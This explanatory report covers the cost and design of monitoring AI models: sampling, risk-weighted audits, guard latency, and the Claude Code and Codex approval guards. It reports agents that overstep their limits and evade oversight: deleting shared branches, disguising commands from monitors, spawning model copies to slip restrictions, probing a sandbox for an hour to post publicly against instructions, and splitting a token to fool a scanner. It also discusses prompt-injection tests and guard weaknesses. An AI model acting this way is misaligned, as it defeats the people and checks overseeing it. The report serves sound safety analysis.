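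true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

but it needs a very accurate false-positive rate. If the company believes that rate is 0.10% and it is really 0.11%, the corrected estimate comes out at more than twice the true one. Having people read all 108 flags costs $108 at the earlier rate of $1 each, and is safer. They would confirm eight, and dividing by the 80% recall gives ten.

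Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each of three policy areas, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in how often users see content that breaks the rules. Dobi and colleagues keep the rates themselves confidential. They found that differences in how the labeller interprets a policy often change the daily figure more than sampling error does, and a larger sample doesn't reduce those differences.

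### Finding repeat offenders

An account that misbehaves often gives the company many chances to notice. If it commits *n* bad acts, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − sampling rate × recall)ⁿ

| Sampling rate | Caught after 1 act | After 10 acts | After 100 acts | Average number of acts up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 1,250 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 125 |
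| 5% | 4% | 34% | 98% | 25 |
| 20% | 16% | 83% | over 99.9% | 6 |

Sampling therefore suits harm that is small each time, such as spam. If 5% of traffic is reviewed, an offender who causes $500 of damage with each act will have caused about $12,500, on average, by the time they are first caught.

The formula assumes the guard's misses are unrelated. If the guard always misses scams with a certain wording, a scammer who sticks to that wording can send thousands without being noticed. Real offenders tend to repeat themselves, so the table probably overstates how well the guard performs.

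A single flag is also poor evidence against an account. Suppose a million innocent accounts have 100 exchanges each. Reviewing 5% of those exchanges costs $62,500 and, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, flags about 5,000 accounts. The company can then review all 100 exchanges in a flagged account for $1.25, or $6,250 for all 5,000 accounts. In that full review, an account with 100 bad acts would produce about 80 flags, while most innocent accounts would produce none beyond the first. Some innocent users would still look suspicious, such as a security researcher whose ordinary questions resemble attacks.

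Reading 1% of accounts in full costs the same as reading 1% of every account's exchanges, but it finds only about 1% of the offenders. However, it can expose a harmful task split into innocent-looking requests. An offender who spreads 100 bad acts across 100 accounts still has a 55% chance of being caught at least once at a 1% sampling rate, but unless the company can link the accounts, it bans only one and the other 99 keep working.

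### Stopping a single act

A small sample will rarely catch a harmful act that happens only once. With a guard of 80% recall, reviewing 1% of traffic catches the act 0.8% of the time, and reviewing 5% catches it 4% of the time. If the review happens after the act, even a catch comes too late to prevent the harm. To stop half of all single acts with the same guard, the company would have to run a blocking check on 62.5% of its traffic.

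Choosing that 62.5% at random would make little economic sense, because if one random check saves more than it costs, checking everything does too. Partial checking is worthwhile only if the company can pick out the riskier exchanges, as a cascade does, or if the chance of being checked changes how users behave.

### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every exchange has the same chance of selection. A stratified sample divides the traffic into groups, such as refund requests and delivery questions, and sets a rate for each. In a risk-weighted sample, the chance of selection rises with a score from a cheap screen. Stratified and risk-weighted samples find more faults for the same money, but their raw results exaggerate how common faults are because they deliberately include a larger share of suspicious exchanges.

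To correct for uneven sampling, the company can weight each reviewed exchange by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones, and the screen marks 50,000 as risky, including 95 of the harmful ones. The company reviews 20% of the marked exchanges and 1% of the rest, or 19,500 in all, for $244. For simplicity, the reviewer in this example makes no mistakes.

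| Group | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful ones found, on average | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 50,000 | 10,000 | 19 | 5 | 95 |
| Not marked | 950,000 | 9,500 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |

Without the weights, the company would conclude that about 1,000 exchanges in a million are harmful, while with them its estimates would average the correct figure of 100. A simple random sample of the same size would contain only about two harmful exchanges, and its estimate would typically be off by about 70 cases, compared with about 30 for the weighted estimate.

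An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one review. The review usually finds nothing harmful in the unmarked group, and the estimate comes out near 95. About one time in 20 it finds a case there, which counts as 100, and the estimate rises to about 195. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) discusses this drawback of small selection probabilities. Its experiments divide by the sum of the weights in the sample actually drawn, which makes the estimates steadier but no longer exactly unbiased.

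Pinterest's system gives each post a selection weight of

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

and the constant ensures that even a post with a very low score has some chance of selection. A chat provider could use the same formula without the views. In a year of daily runs, adding the risk score raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy area, compared with weighting by views alone.

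Sampling can rely too heavily on the risk score. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sample by the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, made the margin nearly three times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring posts then carried very large weights in the estimate. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the estimate stayed unbiased but its margin of error grew by up to 63%. A company can therefore keep using a score that has become less accurate, but it will need more reviews for the same precision.

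Stratifying saves less without a good risk score. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) studies how many answers people should grade when a language model has already graded them all. Setting a separate review rate for each type of judgment saved at most 12.9% of the human reviews. It saved the most when the model predicted human grades well on one type and badly on another, and when the well-predicted type made up most of the work.

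### Why some review has to stay random

A company that reviews only the exchanges its screen flags learns nothing about those the screen misses. Weighting the results can't correct for this, because it works only if every exchange has some chance of being selected for review.

The American tax authority, the IRS, has the same problem. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, but it also audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, find new kinds of misreporting and train the model that scores returns for the targeted audits. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers.

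Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much goes unpaid overall. They ran simulations on data from the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, in which each method chose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimated average | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
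|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Risk-weighted random | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted amounts found the most money but gave badly biased estimates for taxpayers as a whole. Those estimates also varied little, which makes the bias worse because they were consistently wrong. Risk-weighted sampling removed the bias and found nearly as much money, with the difference within the margin of error, but its estimates varied about twice as much as those from a random sample. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias of the highest-amount method by more than half.

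Random sampling finds large gaps in a screen far more easily than small ones. In the weighted example, the screen missed 5 harmful exchanges among the 950,000 it left unmarked. A company using the guard with 80% recall would need to review about 710,000 unmarked exchanges, for $8,900, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 5. If a new trick got 500 harmful exchanges past the screen, about 7,100 reviews costing $89 would give the same chance of catching one. A small daily random sample is therefore a cheap way to detect a sudden failure of the screen, provided that the reviewing guard doesn't miss the same kinds of exchange.

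### What the economics of auditing adds

Economists who study enforcement usually assume that the sampling rate affects how people behave, which we have ignored so far. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) treats offending as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in other ways. Catching more offenders costs more, so Becker asks how many offences a society should tolerate and looks for the spending and punishments that minimize the total loss.

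Suppose each scam message earns a scammer $1, and a ban costs the scammer $50 in lost fees and time. At a sampling rate of 1% and 80% recall, the expected penalty is $0.40 a message, so scamming pays. At 5% it is $2, and a scammer who knows this should stop. The dividing line is

sampling rate = gain ÷ (recall × penalty)

or 2.5% here. If the scammer can replace the account for $5, the line rises to 25%. Making accounts harder to replace, for instance by verifying identities, can therefore save a company a lot of reviewing. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about 63,000 a day. Some of these may well be replacements for accounts banned earlier, and if so, the ban cost their owners little.

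Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model how the inspector responds to the offender too. If nobody scams, the company has a reason to stop reviewing, which would make scamming profitable again. In the stable outcome, both sides act at random. The company checks 2.5% of messages, the rate at which scammers do equally well by scamming or stopping. Scams make up about 1 message in 30,000, the break-even rate calculated earlier if each catch saves $500, so checking costs the company as much as it saves on average. A cheaper guard would then reduce scamming, but a higher penalty would only let the company check fewer messages. The company does better if it can commit to a rate slightly above 2.5% and convince users that it will stick to it, because that deters these scammers altogether. In either case, users mustn't be able to predict which messages the company will check.

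Other researchers have studied when to pay to check what someone reports. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), only the owner of an asset knows what it has yielded unless someone pays to verify it. A lender, for example, can't see a borrower's profits without an audit. Chang (1990), in *The Dynamic Structure of Optimal Debt Contracts*, notes that in the one-period versions of this model the lender should verify only the worst results. The lender has no reason to audit a borrower who repays in full, but one who claims to be unable to might be lying. By the same logic, the shop should check customers who say that a parcel never came and can skip those who confirm that it did.

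These theories apply fairly well to users, because users can notice bans, compare the gain with the risk and move to another service. They apply less well to people who don't know the sampling rate, or who want to do so much damage that they don't care about losing an account.

Deterrence is a poor reason to review more of a deployed model's answers. A customer-service model that promises a refund by mistake gains nothing from it and has no account to lose, so reviewing 5% of its answers instead of 1% won't make it more careful. Its behaviour improves only if the company acts on the findings by changing its instructions, retraining it or replacing it. The company should therefore choose the sampling rate according to how precisely it needs to measure the model's mistakes. A model also repeats itself far more than a workforce does, so one wrong promise found in a sample may come from a misunderstanding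 that affects every customer who asks the same question. The company can search its logs for the other cases.

Acceptance sampling, which factories use to test deliveries, requires no assumption about motives, so it works for models too. The buyer tests a few items from a batch and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. A company could have a new version of its assistant answer 300 old questions and release it only if a reviewer finds no faults. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a version that fails 1% of the time passes this test about 5% of the time, but one that fails 1 time in 10,000 passes 97% of the time. The test therefore keeps out plainly bad versions but provides almost no information about rare disasters. A reviewer that wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers would also reject about a quarter of perfect versions, so a person should confirm each flag before the company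 cancels a release.

### Privacy, retention and published rates

Reviewing conversations later requires storing them, which many business customers don't want their provider to do. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. It can still check each exchange as it happens, but it can't look back through an account's earlier conversations after the first flag or review old traffic with a better guard.

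Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models in June 2026, when its 30-day retention rule took effect. Its reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations, and approved reviewers get access only through a controlled route, such as after an automated flag. This works well for finding repeat offenders but less well for measurement, because people may never see harmful conversations that the automated systems miss.

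The 30-day limit leaves reviewers less to read when they follow up a flag on a slow offender. An account that spreads 100 bad acts evenly over a year has only about eight on file at any time. Scores can be kept longer than the text. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* sets a maximum of two years for flagged prompts and outputs on its consumer services, and seven years for the scores from its safety classifiers. Old scores can reveal a trend, but nobody can check whether they were right once the text has been deleted.

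*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across related exchanges while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert, but its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, by Anthropic, explains that flags go straight to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and that the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining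 your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses and that Anthropic doesn't use the stored conversations to train its classifiers.

These systems let the provider cover all of a customer's traffic automatically, but people can't read a random sample of it to see what the automation missed. Because this traffic has a selection probability of zero, weighting can't correct for its absence from the provider's own estimates. Suppose a fifth of a provider's traffic can't be sampled and the rest shows a fault rate of 1 in 10,000. If the rate in the unsampled fifth could be anywhere from zero to 5 in 10,000, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8 in 10,000, however many exchanges the provider reviews elsewhere.

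These retention pages state how long the companies keep conversations and who may read them, but give no sampling rate. Test scores can't supply one either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, a voice model, cautions that its results on deliberately difficult prompts don't indicate how safe the model is across all production traffic. Labs can review their own coding agents almost completely, but those agents produce less traffic and involve no customer secrets.

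A customer that keeps its own logs can check some of the traffic that would otherwise go unreviewed. A bank with a million exchanges a month could review a random tenth of them for $1,250, or less at batch prices. Staff already cleared to see the material could then read the flagged exchanges.

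## How long does the user wait, and for which checks?

Most users hardly have to wait if a fast screen clears their requests and only the few suspicious ones go on to the stronger guard. With agents, a company can limit the wait to actions that are hard to undo.

A language model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so a reasoning guard spends most of its time writing. If a strong guard takes one second to read an exchange and writes 100 tokens a second, a one-word verdict arrives after about one second, and a verdict with 400 tokens of reasoning arrives after about five.

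### When the check runs

How much of that time the user notices depends on when the check starts. Suppose the cheap model begins its answer after half a second and writes 200 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer is complete after three seconds. Most chat services stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so the user can start reading after half a second. The table gives times from the moment the user presses send.

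| When the check runs | First words, 0.1-second check | First words, 5-second check | Full answer, 5-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or after the answer | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 3.0 s |
| On the prompt, while the model works | 0.5 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| On every 100 tokens, as the model writes | 1.1 s | 6.0 s | 8.0 s |
| On the finished answer | 3.1 s | 8.0 s | 8.0 s |

When the guard checks the prompt while the deployed model works, the user waits only for the slower of the two. A small guard beside a large model usually finishes first and adds no delay. With a strong guard and a cheap model, the user waits two seconds after the answer is ready for the guard to finish. A prompt check also can't catch a bad answer to a harmless question, such as a promise of a refund that the shop's rules don't allow.

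The provider can still stream a guarded answer if the guard checks it in pieces and the user sees each piece only after it passes. Each check rereads the exchange so far, so the cost adds up, as it does with agents. For the example exchange, five checks read 11,500 tokens, compared with 2,500 for a single check. At the round prices, that raises the cost from $0.0125 to $0.0575, or to about $0.02 if each check can use the previous one's cache. A probe avoids the rereading because it scores each token as the model produces it.

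The provider could also show the text at once and withdraw it if the guard flags it. A user reading about four words a second would have read some 20 words by the time the first verdict arrived. That may be soon enough to withdraw a page of dangerous instructions, but it is too late for an address or a password. Withdrawing the text also doesn't help when software acts on the answer immediately.

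Holding the whole answer until the check ends is the safest and slowest option. Even a 0.1-second check delays the first words by 2.6 seconds, because the user can't start reading until the model has finished writing. For a 50-token reply, which the model finishes in 0.75 seconds, the same check delays the first words by only 0.35 seconds.

### Why the average wait misleads

A cascade keeps the long check away from most requests. If a screen takes 0.1 seconds on every request and the stronger guard takes 5 seconds on the 5% that the screen passes on, the average added wait is

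0.1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.35 seconds

The average wait is 0.35 seconds, but 95% of requests take 0.1 seconds, which people hardly notice. The other 5% take 5.1 seconds, and on a voice call that much silence sounds like a lost connection.

The long waits probably fall on the same people repeatedly. A nurse who asks about overdoses all day may wait on most questions, while someone planning a holiday never does. If the waits fell at random, someone who sent 20 messages would have a 64% chance of at least one long wait. Nearly all of those who wait are innocent. The earlier screen catches 95% of the harm, but if 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, about 99.8% of the exchanges it escalates are harmless.

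The delay can cost more than the tokens. Suppose one customer in 100 gives up during a five-second wait and each lost sale is worth $20. The delay then costs $0.20 per check, or $0.0100 per request averaged over all requests, while the stronger guard's tokens cost $0.0006 per request at the round prices. If a faster guard halved both the wait and the lost sales, the company could pay up to $0.10 more per check, eight times the original check's $0.0125 price.

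The five-second figure also assumes that the guard can start at once. Suppose a company can run ten strong checks at a time, or two a second. At 30 requests a second, the screen sends the guard 1.5 a second, and the guard keeps up on average. At 50 requests a second, the screen sends 2.5, and the queue grows by one request every two seconds. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half minutes for its check to start. The company has to decide in advance whether a request must wait for the guard's verdict or may go through without it.

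### What late review gives up

Reviewing an answer afterwards doesn't make the user wait, but it prevents only the harm that somebody can still undo. Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 exchanges causes a $500 loss and that the guard catches 80% of those. Checking every answer before the user sees it prevents $0.040 of loss per exchange. If the shop can recover 40% of the money when it finds a mistake overnight, late review saves $0.016, so blocking is worth $0.024 more per exchange.

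Under the assumptions above, making every customer wait five seconds would cost $0.20 per exchange in lost sales, so a shop without a screen should choose late review. With the 95% screen, few customers wait, so the delay costs only about $0.01, while blocking is still worth $0.0228 more than late review. A shop with that screen should hold the escalated answers until the check ends.

A company can sometimes answer the user immediately and delay only the action that follows. If the shop promises a refund at once but pays it the next morning, a nightly check can stop a wrong payment. The shop may have to tell the customer that the refund is cancelled, but it keeps its $500 and pays the batch price for the check. The same approach works for scheduled emails and for website changes that go live once a day. It doesn't work when the information itself is harmful, because the user has it as soon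 as the answer appears.

A guard that runs after the answer is sent can also read the customer's next message, which may reveal a mistake that nobody could have seen in the answer alone.

### Which of an agent's actions have to wait

Some of an agent's actions are much easier to reverse than others. Reading a file changes nothing, and a programmer can undo an edit if the project is under version control, which keeps every earlier version. Deleting a database or leaking a password may be irreversible. In a 50-step task, waiting for a five-second check at every step adds over four minutes. Waiting at only 7% of the steps adds about 18 seconds.

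Coding agents have traditionally asked their users to approve risky steps. This can take much longer than a check by a model, because the user may be in a meeting. It also works badly when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of such requests, and that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built guards that answer these requests for the user.

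### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, many actions skip the guard. These include file reads, searches and commands that the user has already allowed with a narrow rule. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review them later through version control. The guard checks the rest, including web requests, file changes outside that folder and most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.

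The guard uses the same model in two stages. In the first, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then writes a single token to allow or block the action. It has instructions to block if in doubt. An allowed action runs at once. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reads the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second verdict replaces the first.

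The second stage reads nearly all of its text from the cache because only the final instruction differs from the first stage. At the round prices, rereading a 10,000-token transcript would cost $0.0050 and writing 300 tokens of reasoning $0.0075. The second stage runs on about 8.5% of harmless actions, so it adds about $0.0011 per action on average. Reasoning about every action would add $0.0075 per action and, at 100 tokens a second, delay each one by another three seconds.

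Anthropic tested the guard on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases of overeager behaviour, and on synthetic attempts to leak data. An overeager agent tries to help but does more than the user allowed. For example, one of Anthropic's agents received a vague request to tidy up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, and took this as permission to delete branches on the shared server.

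| Test | After the one-token filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 false blocks per 10,000 harmless actions. But it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which raises the miss rate. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

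Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a miss does. Suppose a false block costs 10 cents in tokens and lost time, and 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. Avoiding the false blocks then saves $0.0081 per action, but the extra misses cost more than that if the average dangerous action does over about $780 of damage. Someone working on a production database might prefer the filter alone.

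The filter alone would interrupt long tasks, though. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With 8.5% of harmless actions blocked, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checks, compared with about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate. A single block does little damage, because it comes with an instruction to look for a safer route, and the agent usually finds one.

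Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results of its tool calls before the guard reads the transcript, so the agent can't persuade the guard to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the guard directly. When the engineers put this material back, the guard did worse on the overeager actions. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

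At launch, the guard was never stronger than the agent. It ran on Sonnet 4.6, and the agent had to be Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a developer's notes on the product. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists Sonnet 5 as the default guard for checks that Claude Code sends itself, and the agent can be Haiku 5.5, a Sonnet or Opus model, or one of the Fable models. Sonnet 5 is presumably stronger than Haiku 5.5, so a Haiku session has a stronger guard watching a cheap model. An Opus or Fable session has a weaker guard unless the user picks another one. Anthropic's March results predate Haiku 5.5, so they don't cover sessions that use it as the agent.

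Each check used to need a separate server request before the action could run. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks the action as part of the agent's own request, which should shorten the wait. If the server returns no verdict, perhaps because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action, so a fault in the guard can hold up the work.

Customers originally paid for the guard's tokens. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would no longer pay for them. Other customers stopped paying in September, when server-side checks became their default, according to the developer's notes. Business customers may still be charged when their network setup prevents a server-side check and Claude Code has to send a separate one. Anthropic now bears most of the cost, and most users can't save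 money by switching the guard off. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files but normally can't use the network. It needs permission for anything outside the sandbox, and since April 2026 users have been able to let a guard called Auto-review decide these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review read the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, so users were interrupted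 three times instead of 720.

The guard was GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. In the researchers' tests, more powerful models were better at recognising risks and working out what the user wanted, which is a reason to pay for a strong guard. Low effort presumably kept the wait and the cost down. Codex also offered ChatGPT users GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini as agents until the end of August 2026. The guard was about as strong as GPT-5.4 and stronger than GPT-5.4 mini.

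If Opus 5.5 reviewed just 7.2% of Haiku 5.5's actions and read as much at each check as Haiku does at each step, the overhead would be about 290%.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| User-approved requests that the guard also approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions that it denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that it denied | 99.3% |
| Runs in a hard monitoring test in which it would deny at least one action | 96.1% |

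A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a file or web page to take control of the agent. The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack, such as those that steal passwords. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the figure to 90.2%, although the researchers often thought the guard was right to treat the cases it let through as not serious. The 96.1% counts a run as caught if the guard denies any action in it, so it is easier to achieve than the same recall on single actions.

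The first row is an imperfect measure of false alarms. People approve almost everything, so a denial of something that a user approved may be correct. Auto-review's 90.3% on overeager actions doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which caught 83%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

The guard in OpenAI's *Auto-review* reads more than Anthropic's does. It reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up before deciding. This gives it more evidence about where a file or job name came from, but also exposes it to persuasion by the agent and to hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own attack tests that people and automated systems could mislead it into approving commands.

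Auto-review does not cover what happens inside the sandbox, and a model that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look routine. The researchers therefore caution against relying on it to stop a model that schemes against its users. OpenAI also reviews its internal agents' work afterwards.

The number of checks depends heavily on where the company or the user draws the boundary. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the guard had taken far more turns in a month than the models the customer had chosen. This is one customer's experience, and a review may use fewer tokens than a turn of coding. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox a little, for example by letting the agent write to one more named folder or run a particular test command. A rule that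 allows every command beginning with "python" would also reduce reviews, but it would let the agent run almost any program unchecked. Claude Code ignores such broad rules in auto mode.

In October 2026 OpenAI made Auto-review free for everyone who signs in with a ChatGPT account, as 机器之心's *OpenAI四连更！API最高档付费砍半，Auto-review全面免费* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says the checks don't count towards those users' limits. OpenAI had released a new version of the guard around the start of August. Customers can't tell from usage reports whether the guard is stronger than the agent, because the reports list it only as "codex-auto-review".

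### Is the model better than a person?

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest direct comparison of people and auto mode. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Because the vendor planted the commands, the result doesn't depend on how strong the agent was.

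Adding the human check to the automatic one would hardly have helped. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked only six of those, so together the two would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

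The study is good evidence that people click through permission requests, but weaker evidence about how carefully developers protect their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a wrong approval couldn't harm their own work. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they may have thought their job was to finish the coding. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. The commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous, which probably suits a guard with written rules against such commands. The guard had missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions, where the danger depended on what the user had meant. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A guard could score 100% by blocking everything, so the result means little without the false-positive rate from the earlier tests.

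Anthropic was testing its own product while preparing to make it the default. It also compared real sessions from May and June, which avoided the artificial setting. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and neither figure includes unflagged sessions.

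Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the guard by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the guard more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The guard's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. This supports the earlier finding that giving a guard more information can be a cheap alternative to buying a stronger one.

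In the second test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts at prompt injection failed against Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the agents themselves, because without any guard the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to prevent, whereas Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI's August version came out too late to be included.

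Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may review requests better when they are rare. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan comes up once and describes the whole task, while permission requests interrupt the work dozens of times a day. If a guard settles 717 of 720 requests, as in OpenAI's example, the user has time to read the other three. Users would probably also be more careful if they knew the guard had flagged a request, but the study with paid testers didn't examine this, because its dangerous commands looked like any other request.

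## What do the labs run, and what do they spend?

The labs mostly run small detectors on public traffic and save their strong models for flagged cases and for their own agents. The costs they have published range from about 1% to 20%, but each is a percentage of a different total. The labs tend to guard their more capable models more heavily, so it is uncommon for a strong model to guard a cheap one.

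OpenAI's posts from October 2025 to October 2026 give the most complete account, because they show one company adding guards as its models became harder to trust.

### Safety Reasoner

OpenAI based its gpt-oss-safeguard models on Safety Reasoner, an internal guard it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, so the usual share was presumably lower.

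The guard's share of total computing is probably highest just after a launch. OpenAI often starts a new model with strict policies and gives Safety Reasoner a relatively large amount of computing to apply them carefully. It then adjusts the policies as it learns what goes wrong. If the guard took 16% of the total at launch and later needed only a quarter as much computing, its share would drop to about 4.5%.

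How much Safety Reasoner checks depends on the product. For image generation and Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, it evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones during generation. For biology and self-harm, it checks the conversations that small, high-recall classifiers flag. OpenAI says this kind of guard takes too much time and computing to apply easily to everything. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if something unsafe is found.

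Safety Reasoner beat gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's own test of written policies. But OpenAI trained it for that one task, so it may be less capable in general than the models it monitors.

### Internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a much more thorough check on the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, reviewed 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. The model read everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's reasoning. The guard was therefore about as strong as the best agents it watched and stronger than the rest.

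Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI reviewed each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people, the more serious ones within 30 minutes. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one properly. Fewer than 1 run in 10,000 produced such an alert. If OpenAI had reviewed a random 1% of runs, it would have seen about ten of these alerts in five months and might have missed some kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI found no sabotage or scheming, but some agents disguised commands so that monitors wouldn't recognise them, and others called further copies of the model to get around restrictions.

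Full review of this kind can cost much less than the work it checks, because an agent processes its transcript again at every step while the guard needs to read it only once. The 50-step task from the cost section costs about $0.70 if Opus 5.5 does the work with caching. A second copy of Opus 5.5 could read the finished transcript and write 1,000 tokens of reasoning for $0.22, adding about 30% to the bill. If the agent reasoned for 300 tokens at each step and the guard read that reasoning too, both costs would rise, but the guard would still add about 30%.

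These are list prices for Anthropic's models, so they give only a rough idea of what OpenAI pays. But that imprecision hardly matters when the agent is cheap. If Haiku 5.5 does the same task for about $0.02, the same review costs more than ten times as much as the task itself.

### Sessions that last for days

Reviewing a session after it ends is of little use if the session runs for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and caused problems OpenAI hadn't predicted from its earlier tests.

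In one case, staff told the model to post the results of a coding benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one looked for a weakness for about an hour and found one.

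In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never saw the whole token. A guard that judges one action at a time could easily approve each step.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a guard that follows the transcript as it grows. The guard can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and later tuned it to interrupt people less often.

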